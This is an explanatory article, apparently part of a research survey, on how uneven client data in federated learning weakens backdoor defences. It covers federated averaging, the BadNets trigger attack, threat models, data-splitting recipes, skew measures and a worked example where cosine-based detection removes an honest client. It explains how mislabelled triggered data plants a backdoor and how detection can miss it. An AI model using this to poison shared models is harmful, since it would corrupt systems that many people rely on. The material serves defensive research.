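# Non-IID data in federated and distributed learning, and its effect on backdoor defences

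## Federated learning, backdoors and the assumption of identical data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones or whole organisations. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model, its update, to a central server, which combines the updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where photos and typed messages are useful for training but private. Google now trains the language models of its Gboard keyboard this way, according to Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list two more uses, personalising Apple's Siri and credit rating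 for small firms at WeBank.

The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check how a client produced its update. A malicious client can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. Many defences look for updates that differ from the rest. This works best when honest clients hold similar data, but their data usually differs.

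### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model.
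3. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the error on a small batch of examples.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

In federated averaging, the standard algorithm, the server combines the updates by taking a weighted mean. Let $w_t$ be the parameters at the start of round $t$, and $S_t$ the set of selected clients. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total over the selected clients. The client ends its local training with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, so its update is $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The new shared model is

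$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

A client with 600 examples thus counts six times as much as a client with 100. Security researchers often give every client the same weight instead. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, that this prevents a malicious client from gaining influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

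McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of two neural networks produces a useful network. Each network classified handwritten digits and was trained on its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. This is why all clients download the same model at the start of every round. Both sets of 600 were random samples from one collection, though, so the experiment shows that averaging can work when clients hold similar data.

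If each client takes only one gradient step, computed on all of its data, the weighted average equals one gradient step on the selected clients' pooled data. Clients normally take many steps per round, because communication is slow compared with local computation. The equivalence then no longer holds, and the local models can drift apart.

The number of clients varies widely. For phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, drawn from a population of at least a million, and 500 to 10,000 rounds of training. A federation of hospitals or banks might have between 2 and 100 members, most of which take part in every round. This matters to an attacker because a compromised hospital can attack in every round, whereas a compromised phone may never be selected twice.

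### What IID means

Training inside a data centre also divides the data among many machines. There, however, one owner holds everything and can shuffle the examples before dividing them, so each machine receives a random sample of the whole. McMahan and colleagues express the consequence in a formula. Let $f(w)$ be the average error of model $w$ on all the data, and $F_k(w)$ its average error on client $k$'s part. If the examples are assigned uniformly at random, then

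$$\mathbb{E}[F_k(w)] = f(w),$$

where the expectation is over the random assignment. Every client then faces, up to sampling noise, the same problem. In federated learning nobody can shuffle, because the data may not leave their owners, and $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$.

Data is "independent and identically distributed", or IID, when it meets two conditions. *Identically distributed* means that all examples come from the same distribution. If $P_i(x, y)$ is the probability that an example drawn from client $i$ has input $x$ and label $y$, then $P_i = P_j$ for every pair of clients $i$ and $j$. *Independent* means that, once the distribution is known, seeing one example gives no further information about which example comes next.

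Data can be identically distributed without being independent, and independent without being identically distributed. Consecutive frames of a video may all follow the same distribution, yet each frame nearly determines the next. Shuffling the data on the device generally fixes this. Client selection creates a harder case, which Avent and colleagues also describe. Phones tend to be charging and idle at night, so the clients available at any moment come disproportionately from certain longitudes, and the mix changes over the day. When researchers call federated data non-IID, though, they typically mean that different clients have different distributions.

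In practice, data usually differ from one client to the next. A phone holds one person's words and photos, which are not a random sample of the population's. Some emoji are popular in one demographic group and almost absent from another. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoor defences on non-IID data, gives the example of a specialised hospital, whose records contain an unusually high share of the diseases it treats. Large banks have far more customers than small ones, and loan applicants differ from one US state to the next. Clients may differ in their labels, their inputs or only the amount of data they hold, and real datasets probably mix all of these differences. Avent and colleagues conclude that the IID assumption almost never holds in practice. Theorists keep it partly because it makes the mathematics much easier, and partly as a baseline for measuring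 the effect of heterogeneity.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early and much-copied backdoor attack. The researchers trained a network to recognise US traffic signs, and added to its training data copies of stop signs with a yellow square near the bottom, about the size of a Post-it note. They labelled these copies "speed limit". The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, so a buyer who checked only the average would have noticed almost no difference. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

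The yellow square is the trigger, the feature of the input that activates the backdoor. A trigger can also occur naturally. For instance, an attacker might train a model to classify every green car as a bird, and would then not have to alter any images after training.

Two numbers describe the result. *Main-task accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoors planted by several clients together, define it as

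$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f_w(x \oplus g) = y^* \,\big|\, y \neq y^*\big],$$

where $f_w$ is the model with parameters $w$, $x \oplus g$ is the input $x$ with the trigger $g$ applied, $y$ is the true label and $y^*$ is the attacker's target. The condition $y \neq y^*$ leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, since a perfectly clean model would give the "attacker's" answer on those.

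A high attack success rate does not always prove that someone has planted a backdoor. Some attackers optimise the trigger until it resembles the target class. With one such trigger, Dao and colleagues measured success rates of up to 60% on a standard image dataset before the attacker had poisoned any training. A low rate is also not enough to show that a defence works, because a server that rejected every update would block all backdoors but learn nothing. Researchers therefore have to report the attack success rate together with the model's accuracy on clean data.

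### Backdoors are not the attacks that most theory covers

Other attackers only want the model to perform badly. In a sign-flipping attack, for example, a client computes its gradient correctly but sends the negative of it, pushing the model away from the solution. Zhang and colleagues note that most attacks that manipulate updates directly are untargeted in this sense.

The theory of defence developed in response to such attacks. It uses the idea of a Byzantine fault from distributed computing, where a faulty component may output anything. A Byzantine client may likewise send any update, through malice or malfunction, and the theorems give conditions under which training still converges to a good model. That update could contain a backdoor, so limits on a Byzantine client's influence are relevant to backdoors too. But convergence is a weak guarantee against backdoors, since the backdoored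 traffic-sign network had also converged and its accuracy was fine.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, objected early on that Byzantine-tolerant methods aim to ensure convergence rather than the integrity of the model. They added that the methods of the time assumed IID data or similar conditions, which federated learning violates by design. Avent and colleagues likewise found that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against backdoors, because a backdoor changes the model's answers on only a small number of inputs. But they see a continuum between the two kinds of attack, since a backdoor ruins overall accuracy if its trigger is a feature present in every test input.

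### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

The usual threat model gives the attacker complete control over a few clients. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' version, the attacker chooses those clients' training data and training procedure, can edit the parameters before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker does not control the server's aggregation rule or the honest clients, who train as instructed. Dao and colleagues let the attacker compromise and coordinate 10% of clients, but assume that the attacker does not know the server's aggregation rule. A weaker attacker can tamper with data but not with the training software.

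For the defence, Dao and colleagues assume a trustworthy server that can read every individual update but has no access to clients' data and no clean dataset of its own. Some defences give the server a small clean dataset, but the benchmark excludes that option on the grounds that it contradicts the privacy guarantees that motivate federated learning. The server can detect that an update is unusual, but it is hard to infer whether the cause is an attack or an honest client, such as a hospital, with unusual data, because the server cannot inspect that data.

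The server may not even have access to individual updates. Updates can leak information about the data behind them, so operators may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that *DisAgg* (2026) describes as revealing only the aggregate of all updates to the server. *CQSA* (2026) notes that this limits the server's ability to detect Byzantine clients. The server-side backdoor defences that *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) reviews all need the full set of updates in every round, for instance to compute the distance between each pair.

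How much this matters in practice depends on how widely operators use secure aggregation. Google has deployed two generations of the protocol at scale, according to Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, but their use remained limited because phones had to stay online through several exchanges of messages. A newer Google protocol needs only one message per phone. If it makes secure aggregation routine, fewer systems will be able to use defences that inspect individual updates.

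### Where a defence can act

A server can intervene at three points in a round:

- *While it combines the updates.* Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of a few extreme updates, such as the median of each parameter.
- *Before it combines them.* Detection methods score each client's update and exclude the suspicious ones.
- *After it has combined them.* Repair methods try to remove a backdoor from the finished model, for example by pruning neurons.

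Dao and colleagues add another group, for defences that change how clients train. The boundaries between groups are loose. Krum, a well-known rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, counts as robust aggregation in their scheme, while a variant that keeps several updates counts as detection. Ye and colleagues see two advantages of detection over repair: it can stop a backdoor before it enters the model, and it identifies the clients responsible.

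Most robust aggregation and detection methods can't see clients' data, so they infer what a normal update looks like from the other clients' updates. They assume, as Ye and colleagues describe, that honest updates lie close together and malicious ones lie outside the cluster. It is reasonable to expect honest updates to cluster under IID data, because each client's data are a random sample of the whole and each honest gradient therefore estimates the same quantity, the gradient of $f$. Honest clients then differ only through sampling noise, which shrinks as they hold more data, so an update far outside the cluster needs another explanation.

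Not every defence relies on this assumption. FoolsGold, for instance, treats updates that are too similar as a sign that attackers are working together. But *FedSurrogate* (2026) points out that on non-IID data, some honest clients may also send closely aligned updates, so FoolsGold could mistake them for attackers.

When clients' distributions differ, their gradients estimate different quantities, and collecting more data does not remove the difference. Ye and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each honest client holds examples of only one class. An attacker gives a set of rare images the same false label. Each honest client also trains the model to assign a single label to all its examples, so its behaviour no longer clearly distinguishes it from the attacker.

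## How a dataset is split into non-IID parts, and how the skew is measured

Few public datasets come already divided among real clients, so most researchers split an ordinary dataset into parts. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, explain that privacy rules make real federated data hard to obtain, that it is difficult to tell how skewed such data are, and that the number of clients is fixed. An artificial split lets the researcher choose the skew and the number of clients. Li, Diao and colleagues concede that artificial parts may not differ in the way that real clients' data do.

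### Six kinds of scene

The Intel Image Classification dataset, first released by Intel for an online contest, is a convenient example. It contains photographs of six kinds of scene: buildings, forest, glacier, mountain, sea and street. *Intel-Image-Classification*, miladfa7's copy on Hugging Face, has about 24,300 images. The count varies between copies, because another version, the *Clean Intel Scene Classification Dataset*, leaves out broken files, duplicates and outliers. The example is illustrative, since no published test of a backdoor defence seems to divide these scenes by class.

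Suppose the six classes are equally large and six clients share the images. In a random split, each client gets about 4,050 images, with close to one-sixth from each class. In a split by class, one client might hold only buildings and streets, another only forests and mountains, and a third only glaciers and sea.

Total variation distance puts a number on the difference. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of class $c$ in two sets of images, the distance between the sets is

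$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c| .$$

It runs from 0, when the shares are equal, to 1, when the sets have no class in common. It is also the fraction of images in one set that would have to change class for the shares to match. A client with two classes in equal amounts has shares of 1/2, 1/2 and four zeros, while the whole dataset has 1/6 for every class. The distance between them is

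$$\frac{1}{2}\left[2\left(\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{6}\right) + 4\cdot\frac{1}{6}\right] = \frac{2}{3}.$$

More generally, a client with $k$ of $C$ balanced classes is at distance $1 - k/C$ from the whole dataset. If the researcher splits the scenes into two parts with three classes each, each part is at distance 1/2 from the whole dataset and at distance 1 from the other part. A published distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it compares a client with the whole dataset or with another client.

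Sampling noise makes the distance slightly above zero even for a random split. It averages about 0.01 for clients with 4,050 scenes and is above 0.1 for clients with only 60, so small clients look somewhat skewed even when their data are IID.

### What can differ between clients

The probability of drawing an image $x$ with label $y$ can be factored in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

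Any of the four factors can vary from client to client, and so can the amount of data. This gives the five cases that Li and colleagues use:

- *Label skew:* $P(y)$ differs. A client in a city has mostly buildings and streets, and one in the Alps has mostly mountains and glaciers.
- *Feature skew:* $P(x)$ differs, but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. One client takes photographs in fog and another in sunshine, and both would give any particular photograph the same label.
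- *Changed class appearance:* $P(x \mid y)$ differs. Two clients have equally many buildings, but one has glass towers and the other stone farmhouses.
- *Changed labelling:* $P(y \mid x)$ differs. One client files a snow-covered peak under "mountain" and another files the same picture under "glacier".
- *Quantity skew:* $P(x,y)$ is the same everywhere, but one client has 10,000 scenes and another has 200.

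These cases overlap. A client with no forest images will have fewer green pixels, so label skew normally changes $P(x)$ too. It can also change $P(y \mid x)$. For example, a photograph of a snowy slope may be as typical of glaciers as of mountains. A client with equal numbers of both should give each label a probability of 50%, while a client with nine mountains for every glacier should give "mountain" a probability of 90%. Both clients are honest, and each is right about its own data.

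Research has concentrated on a few of these cases. Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning*, reviewed 235 papers and found that label skew was the most studied, followed by quantity skew. Li and colleagues set aside the case where the same class looks different across clients, because it mainly concerns vertical federated learning, in which clients hold different information about the same people or objects. Ye and colleagues leave it out of their backdoor experiments for the same reason. They also leave out the case where clients label similar data differently, because few federated studies include it.

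Both omissions seem hard to justify for backdoor research. An ordinary federation can easily include one client with images of glass towers and another with images of farmhouses. A backdoor also involves a change in labelling, since the attacker mislabels the triggered images. If all honest clients in an experiment label images the same way, the experiment doesn't test whether the defence can distinguish an attacker from an honest client who labels images differently.

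### Splits by class

The simplest recipe gives every client a fixed number of classes, $k$. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning*, describe two steps:

1. Assign $k$ different labels to each client at random.
2. For each label, shuffle its examples and divide them equally among the clients that have the label.

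With six clients and $k = 2$, each scene class goes to two clients on average. But purely random assignment can give one class to four clients and another to none, so Ye and colleagues first spread the labels evenly. A related method, sharding, sorts the examples by label, cuts the sorted list into equal pieces and gives each client a fixed number of pieces. McMahan and colleagues used it for handwritten digits, with two pieces per client. Jimenez and colleagues found sharding in 20% of the papers they reviewed.

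*FL-PBM* (2026) splits a traffic-sign dataset by class to test a backdoor defence. In the non-IID version of its larger experiment, each client holds three to six classes with 100 to 200 images per class. In the IID version, each client holds all ten classes with 150 images per class. The amount of data also differs between the two versions, although the paper presents the comparison as a way to isolate the effect of heterogeneity. A non-IID client has 300 to 1,200 images and an IID client has 1,500, so some of any difference in the results could come from the smaller datasets.

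Other methods give each client one main label and smaller amounts of the rest. Jimenez and colleagues describe a version with as many clients as classes, in which a share $q$ of each class goes to a different client and the other clients divide the remainder equally. With six scene classes, $q = 1/6$ gives every client the same mixture and $q = 1$ gives every client a single class. For values in between, the distance between a client's class mixture and that of the whole dataset is $q - 1/6$.

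*ZORRO* (2025), a defence for settings where client and server each train part of a network, uses a parameter $d$, the "IID degree", which falls as skew increases, unlike $q$. A fraction $d$ of a client's data is drawn at random from the whole dataset, and the rest comes from the client's main label. Some of the random examples also have that label, so its share is $1 - d + d/6$, and the distance from the whole dataset is $\frac{5}{6}(1-d)$. This distance is 0.42 at $d = 0.5$, compared with 0.33 at $q = 0.5$. Jimenez and colleagues list a third parameter, the percentage of non-IID data, where 20% means that a fifth of the dataset is split by label and the rest at random.

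### The Dirichlet split

The most common recipe, which Jimenez and colleagues found in 27% of their papers, draws the shares at random. The Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. In its symmetric form it has a single parameter $\alpha > 0$, and its density is

$$f(p_1, \dots, p_K) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i^{\alpha - 1}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so the density is highest where some of the shares are close to zero. When $\alpha$ is large, the shares are nearly equal. *FedAgain* (2026), which trains a model to identify kidney stones, applies the distribution to each class in turn:

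1. For class $c$, draw a list $(p_{c,1}, \dots, p_{c,K})$ from the Dirichlet distribution, with one share for each of the $K$ clients.
2. Give client $i$ the fraction $p_{c,i}$ of the examples in class $c$.
3. Draw a new list for the next class, and repeat until every class has been divided.

Each client's share of a class has mean $1/K$ and variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_{c,i}) = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)}{K\alpha + 1}.$$

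With six clients, the mean share is 0.167. The standard deviation is about 0.29 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.19 at $\alpha = 0.5$, two values that many papers use. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.37, which would require one client to get the entire class every time. The two settings differ more than these standard deviations suggest. A client gets less than 1% of a given class 56% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$, but only 17% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, most clients therefore have hardly any forests, and one or two have nearly all of them.

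Dividing each class separately also gives the clients different amounts of data. *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (2019), an early paper to use this method, notes that client sizes become highly variable. For the scenes at $\alpha = 0.1$, each client holds on average 17% of the entire dataset, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. An experiment nominally about label skew therefore also contains quantity skew, and federated averaging gives the larger clients more weight.

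Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, instead use the distribution to draw one list of class proportions for each client, then fill the client with a fixed number of images in those proportions. In their experiment, 100 clients have 500 images each, so there is no quantity skew. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) also draws class proportions for each client, at $\alpha = 0.1$. The two conventions both use $\alpha$, but the same value need not produce equally skewed splits.

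A second difference is that Hsu and colleagues draw from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha\, p)$, where $p$ is the list of class shares in the whole dataset. These shares add up to one, so $\alpha$ is divided among the classes. With ten balanced classes, each class gets the parameter $\alpha/10$ instead of $\alpha$, which makes the split more uneven. With many clients, the per-class recipe produces nearly the same label distributions as a per-client draw in which each class gets the full $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.5$ in the per-class recipe corresponds to about $\alpha = 5$ in Hsu and colleagues' notation.

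For six balanced classes, the recipes give these average distances from the whole dataset:

| Recipe | Setting | Mean total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Main label | $q = 0.5$ | 0.33 |
| Dirichlet, full $\alpha$ for each class | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.44 |
| Three classes per client | $k = 3$ | 0.50 |
| Dirichlet, full $\alpha$ for each class | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.67 |
| Two classes per client | $k = 2$ | 0.67 |
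| Dirichlet, $\alpha$ spread over the classes | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.69 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha$ spread over the classes | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.80 |
| One class per client | $k = 1$ | 0.83 |

The Dirichlet rows assume one draw per client. In these rows, the skew at $\alpha = 0.5$ ranges from moderate to more severe than with two classes per client. The average distance also hides variation between clients. When each client has two classes, all clients are equally far from the full dataset, whereas a Dirichlet split with the same average distance gives some clients practically one class and others three or four.

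The backdoor benchmark of Dao and colleagues uses $\alpha = 0.5$ for its non-IID image experiments. For the IID version, it divides each class evenly among all clients, so the class shares are more uniform than random sampling would make them.

### Splits that change the images

One way to create feature skew is to divide the images evenly among clients and then add random noise, with more noise for each successive client. Ye and colleagues give client $i$ of $M$ Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma i/M$, while Li, Wu and colleagues describe the same method with $\sigma i/M$ as the *variance*. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the last client's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first version and about 0.32 in the second, so anyone reproducing a result has to check which version the code uses.

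Noise may be a weak test. Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Dataset Simulation*, argue that added noise and rotations seldom make federated training much harder, because a network can learn features unaffected by them, especially if the clients already train on randomly altered copies of their images. A difference between clients matters more when it is related to the label. For example, the amount of snow in a picture helps distinguish a glacier from a mountain, but graininess does not.

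They propose to divide images by content instead. A network already trained on other images turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then sorts the pictures into as many groups as there are clients, and each client gets one. The method needs no class labels, so it also works for tasks such as outlining the objects in a picture, where an image does not belong to a single class. But it still separates classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the average label divergence between ten clients was 0.655, compared with 0.572 for a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.005 for a random split. The clients therefore differed in both labels and features, so an experiment on them could not show which difference caused a defence to fail.

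Some datasets come with a natural division. FEMNIST, a collection of 805,263 handwritten characters, records who wrote each one. When every writer is a client, the clients differ in handwriting. Ye and colleagues instead distribute the writers randomly and equally among their clients. This probably makes the clients more alike, because a client with many writers has a mixture of styles.

Geography is another natural way to split data, and it usually changes both labels and features. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2020, *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution*) split photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, a site where volunteers upload their observations. One split makes each of 9,275 contributors a client. Another divides the Earth's surface into cells, then repeatedly divides cells into four until none has more than a chosen number of images. This gives between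 11 and 3,606 clients, depending on the number chosen. Both splits are partly artificial, because Hsu, Qi and Brown first dropped rare species and cut each remaining species to 100 images.

*FoggyTrust* (2026), which tests a defence against malicious clients, comes closer to the scene example. It splits wildlife-camera photographs among three groups of ten clients, one group for each biome. Ye and colleagues use loan applications divided by US state, giving 51 clients that differ in both their applicants and their amount of data. The Intel scenes have no obvious equivalent, since miladfa7's copy has no field for the photographer or the place.

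A researcher can produce quantity skew simply, by using a single draw from a Dirichlet distribution to set each client's share of the dataset and then filling the clients with random examples. With six clients at $\alpha = 0.1$, on average more than half would get fewer than 243 of the 24,300 scenes. Jimenez and colleagues describe a variant that guarantees every client a minimum number of examples. They found no method that controls two or three kinds of skew at once.

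### Measuring labels and features

Most measures of skew compare class shares. *Single-Round Clustered Federated Learning via Data Collaboration Analysis for Non-IID Data* (2026) uses total variation distance partly because it still works when a client lacks a class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, does not always work. It contains the term $p_c \log(p_c/q_c)$, which is infinite if the second set has no examples of a class that the first set has. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each set with the average of the two:

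$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}.$$

With natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when two clients share no classes. Jimenez and colleagues warn that both divergences can be inaccurate when clients have few examples.

Cruder measures count the classes each client holds. One index in Jimenez and colleagues' review is $1 - (c-1)/(C-1)$, where $c$ is the largest number of classes that any client holds and $C$ is the total. If each client holds two of six scene classes, the index is 0.8. But if each client has 95% of its images in one class and 1% in each of the other five, the index is 0, the same as for perfectly IID data, even though the total variation distance between each client's class distribution and that of the whole dataset is 0.78.

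Comparing class shares cannot detect fog, a different style of building or a disagreement over what to label a glacier. To measure differences between images, Siomos and colleagues pass them through a fixed network and compare the resulting features. On Tiny-ImageNet with ten clients, they tried a split in which a language model had sorted the images by visual properties. Its label divergence was 0.240, less than half that of the Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.1$, but its Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the features, was about the same, at 42 against 39 for the Dirichlet split.

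The Fréchet distance, a measure of feature skew, can rise even when the skew does not. For a random split of Pascal VOC, a smaller dataset of photographs with marked objects, the average Fréchet distance was 52 with five clients and 130 with 20, while the maximum mean discrepancy, another feature measure, stayed close to zero. The images came from one distribution in both cases, so the increase in Fréchet distance must reflect the smaller number of images per client. A Fréchet distance is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for a random split of the same data into the same number of parts.

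It is also possible to compare images and labels together. The $\mathcal{C}$-divergence in Li, Wu and colleagues' benchmark trains a classifier $g$ to tell which of two clients an example came from, and measures its success by

$$D_{ij} = \max_g \left|\Pr_i[g(x,y)=1] - \Pr_j[g(x,y)=1]\right| .$$

If $g$ could be any function, this measure would equal the total variation distance between the joint distributions $P_i(x,y)$ and $P_j(x,y)$. Because $g$ takes the label as well as the image as input, it could detect that one client labels snowy peaks as mountains and the other labels them as glaciers. In practice, the result depends on how good the classifier is, and each pair of clients needs its own trained classifier. The measure also misses quantity skew, which leaves $P(x,y)$ unchanged.

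### Measuring gradients

The theory of robust aggregation measures the effect of the data on training instead of the data themselves. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses gradient dissimilarity, the average squared distance of honest clients' gradients from their mean:

$$G(w) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \left\|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\right\|^2 .$$

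Here $H$ is the set of honest clients, $F_i$ is client $i$'s average error and $F_H$ is the mean of these errors over $H$. Theorems about robust aggregation typically assume an upper bound on this quantity.

The last layer of a classifier shows how it relates to label skew. This layer usually has one adjustable constant, or bias, for each class. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the bias of class $c$ is the average probability that the model gives to $c$, minus the share of $c$ in the client's data. Suppose that an untrained model gives every scene class a probability of 1/6. If each client has two classes and the clients together are balanced, the biases alone contribute

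$$2\left(\frac{1}{6}-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 4\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{3}$$

to $G$. With three classes per client they contribute 1/6, so on this part of the network less label skew means less dissimilarity.

But the relation changes during training. If the model learns to classify every image correctly and with full confidence, its average probabilities match each client's class shares and these gradients vanish, even though the clients' label distributions are still 2/3 away from that of the whole dataset. Gradient dissimilarity therefore depends on the model and its stage of training, so a single value cannot describe a dataset.

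$G$ has the advantage of responding to anything that makes clients' gradients differ, including changed labelling and differences in the images. However, it does not identify the cause, and because it is an average, one very unusual client can produce the same value as many slightly unusual ones. Its scale is also arbitrary, since multiplying the loss by ten multiplies $G$ by 100. A researcher running a simulation can compute $G$ because they know which clients are honest, but a server under attack would first have to work out which clients belong in $H$.

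## How uneven data change the updates that clients send

A client's gradient is an average over its own examples, so it depends on how many examples the client has of each class. Let $\mu_c(w)$ be the average gradient over all images of class $c$, and $q_{k,c}$ the share of class $c$ in client $k$'s data. Then

$$\nabla F_k(w) = \sum_c q_{k,c}\,\mu_c(w) + \epsilon_k ,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ arises because a client's images of a class are never exactly average. *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026) uses the same decomposition for physics problems, with groups of similar solutions in place of classes.

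If the examples of each class follow the same distribution at every client, $\epsilon_k$ is only sampling noise, which shrinks with more data. Apart from this noise, the gradients of two clients can differ by up to $2M$ times the total variation distance between their class proportions, where $M$ is the length of the longest class gradient.

### The gradient of the output biases

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score $z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$. Here $h(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image, $w_c$ is a list of weights and $b_c$ is the bias. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

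$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The cross-entropy loss for an image with label $y$ is $-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising $b_c$ raises $z_c$ by the same amount, so the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial b_c} = p_c(x) - \mathbf{1}[y=c],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ is 1 if the image belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the client's data gives $\bar p_c - q_c$, the predicted share of the class minus its actual share. One gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the bias by

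$$\Delta b_c = \eta\,(q_c - \bar p_c).$$

A client's update raises the bias for classes that are more common in its data than the model predicts, and lowers it for the others. *Federated Mixture of Experts* (2021) notes that this exposes the client's data. An untrained model gives all classes roughly equal probabilities, so a server that receives an update from one training step on such a model can infer the client's class shares directly.

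### Three honest clients and an attacker

Take the six scene classes and a model that gives each a probability of 1/6. One honest client has buildings and streets in equal numbers, another has forests and mountains, and a third has glaciers and sea. A malicious client has equally many images of all six classes, but has changed the label of a random fifth of them to "street". Its share of each other class falls to $\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{6} = \frac{2}{15}$, and its share of "street" rises to $\frac{2}{15}+\frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{3}$. Subtracting 1/6 from each share gives the bias updates, in units of $\eta$:

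| Client | Buildings | Forest | Glacier | Mountain | Sea | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and street | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Forest and mountain | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Glacier and sea | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Malicious | −1/30 | −1/30 | −1/30 | −1/30 | −1/30 | 1/6 |

Many defences compare updates by their cosine, the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the two lengths. It is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposites. Each honest update has squared length $2\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^2 + 4\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{3}$. For any two honest clients,

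$$\cos = \frac{4\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)\left(-\frac{1}{6}\right) + 2\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^2}{1/3} = \frac{-1/6}{1/3} = -0.5 .$$

The malicious update has squared length $5\left(\frac{1}{30}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{30}$. Its cosine with the buildings-and-street client is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{3}\left(-\frac{1}{30}\right) + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{6} + 4\cdot\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{30}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{30}}} = \frac{1/15}{0.105} \approx 0.63,$$

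and with each of the other two it is

$$\frac{2\cdot\frac{1}{3}\left(-\frac{1}{30}\right) - \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{6} + 3\cdot\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{30}}{0.105} = \frac{-1/30}{0.105} \approx -0.32 .$$

The malicious client's average similarity to the honest clients is therefore 0, while each honest client averages −0.5 with the other two honest clients. A server has no record of which clients are honest, so it would compare each client with all three others. The averages are then 0 for the malicious client, −0.12 for the buildings-and-street client and −0.44 for the other two honest clients. A rule that removes the least similar client removes one of those two, along with all the honest data on two classes.

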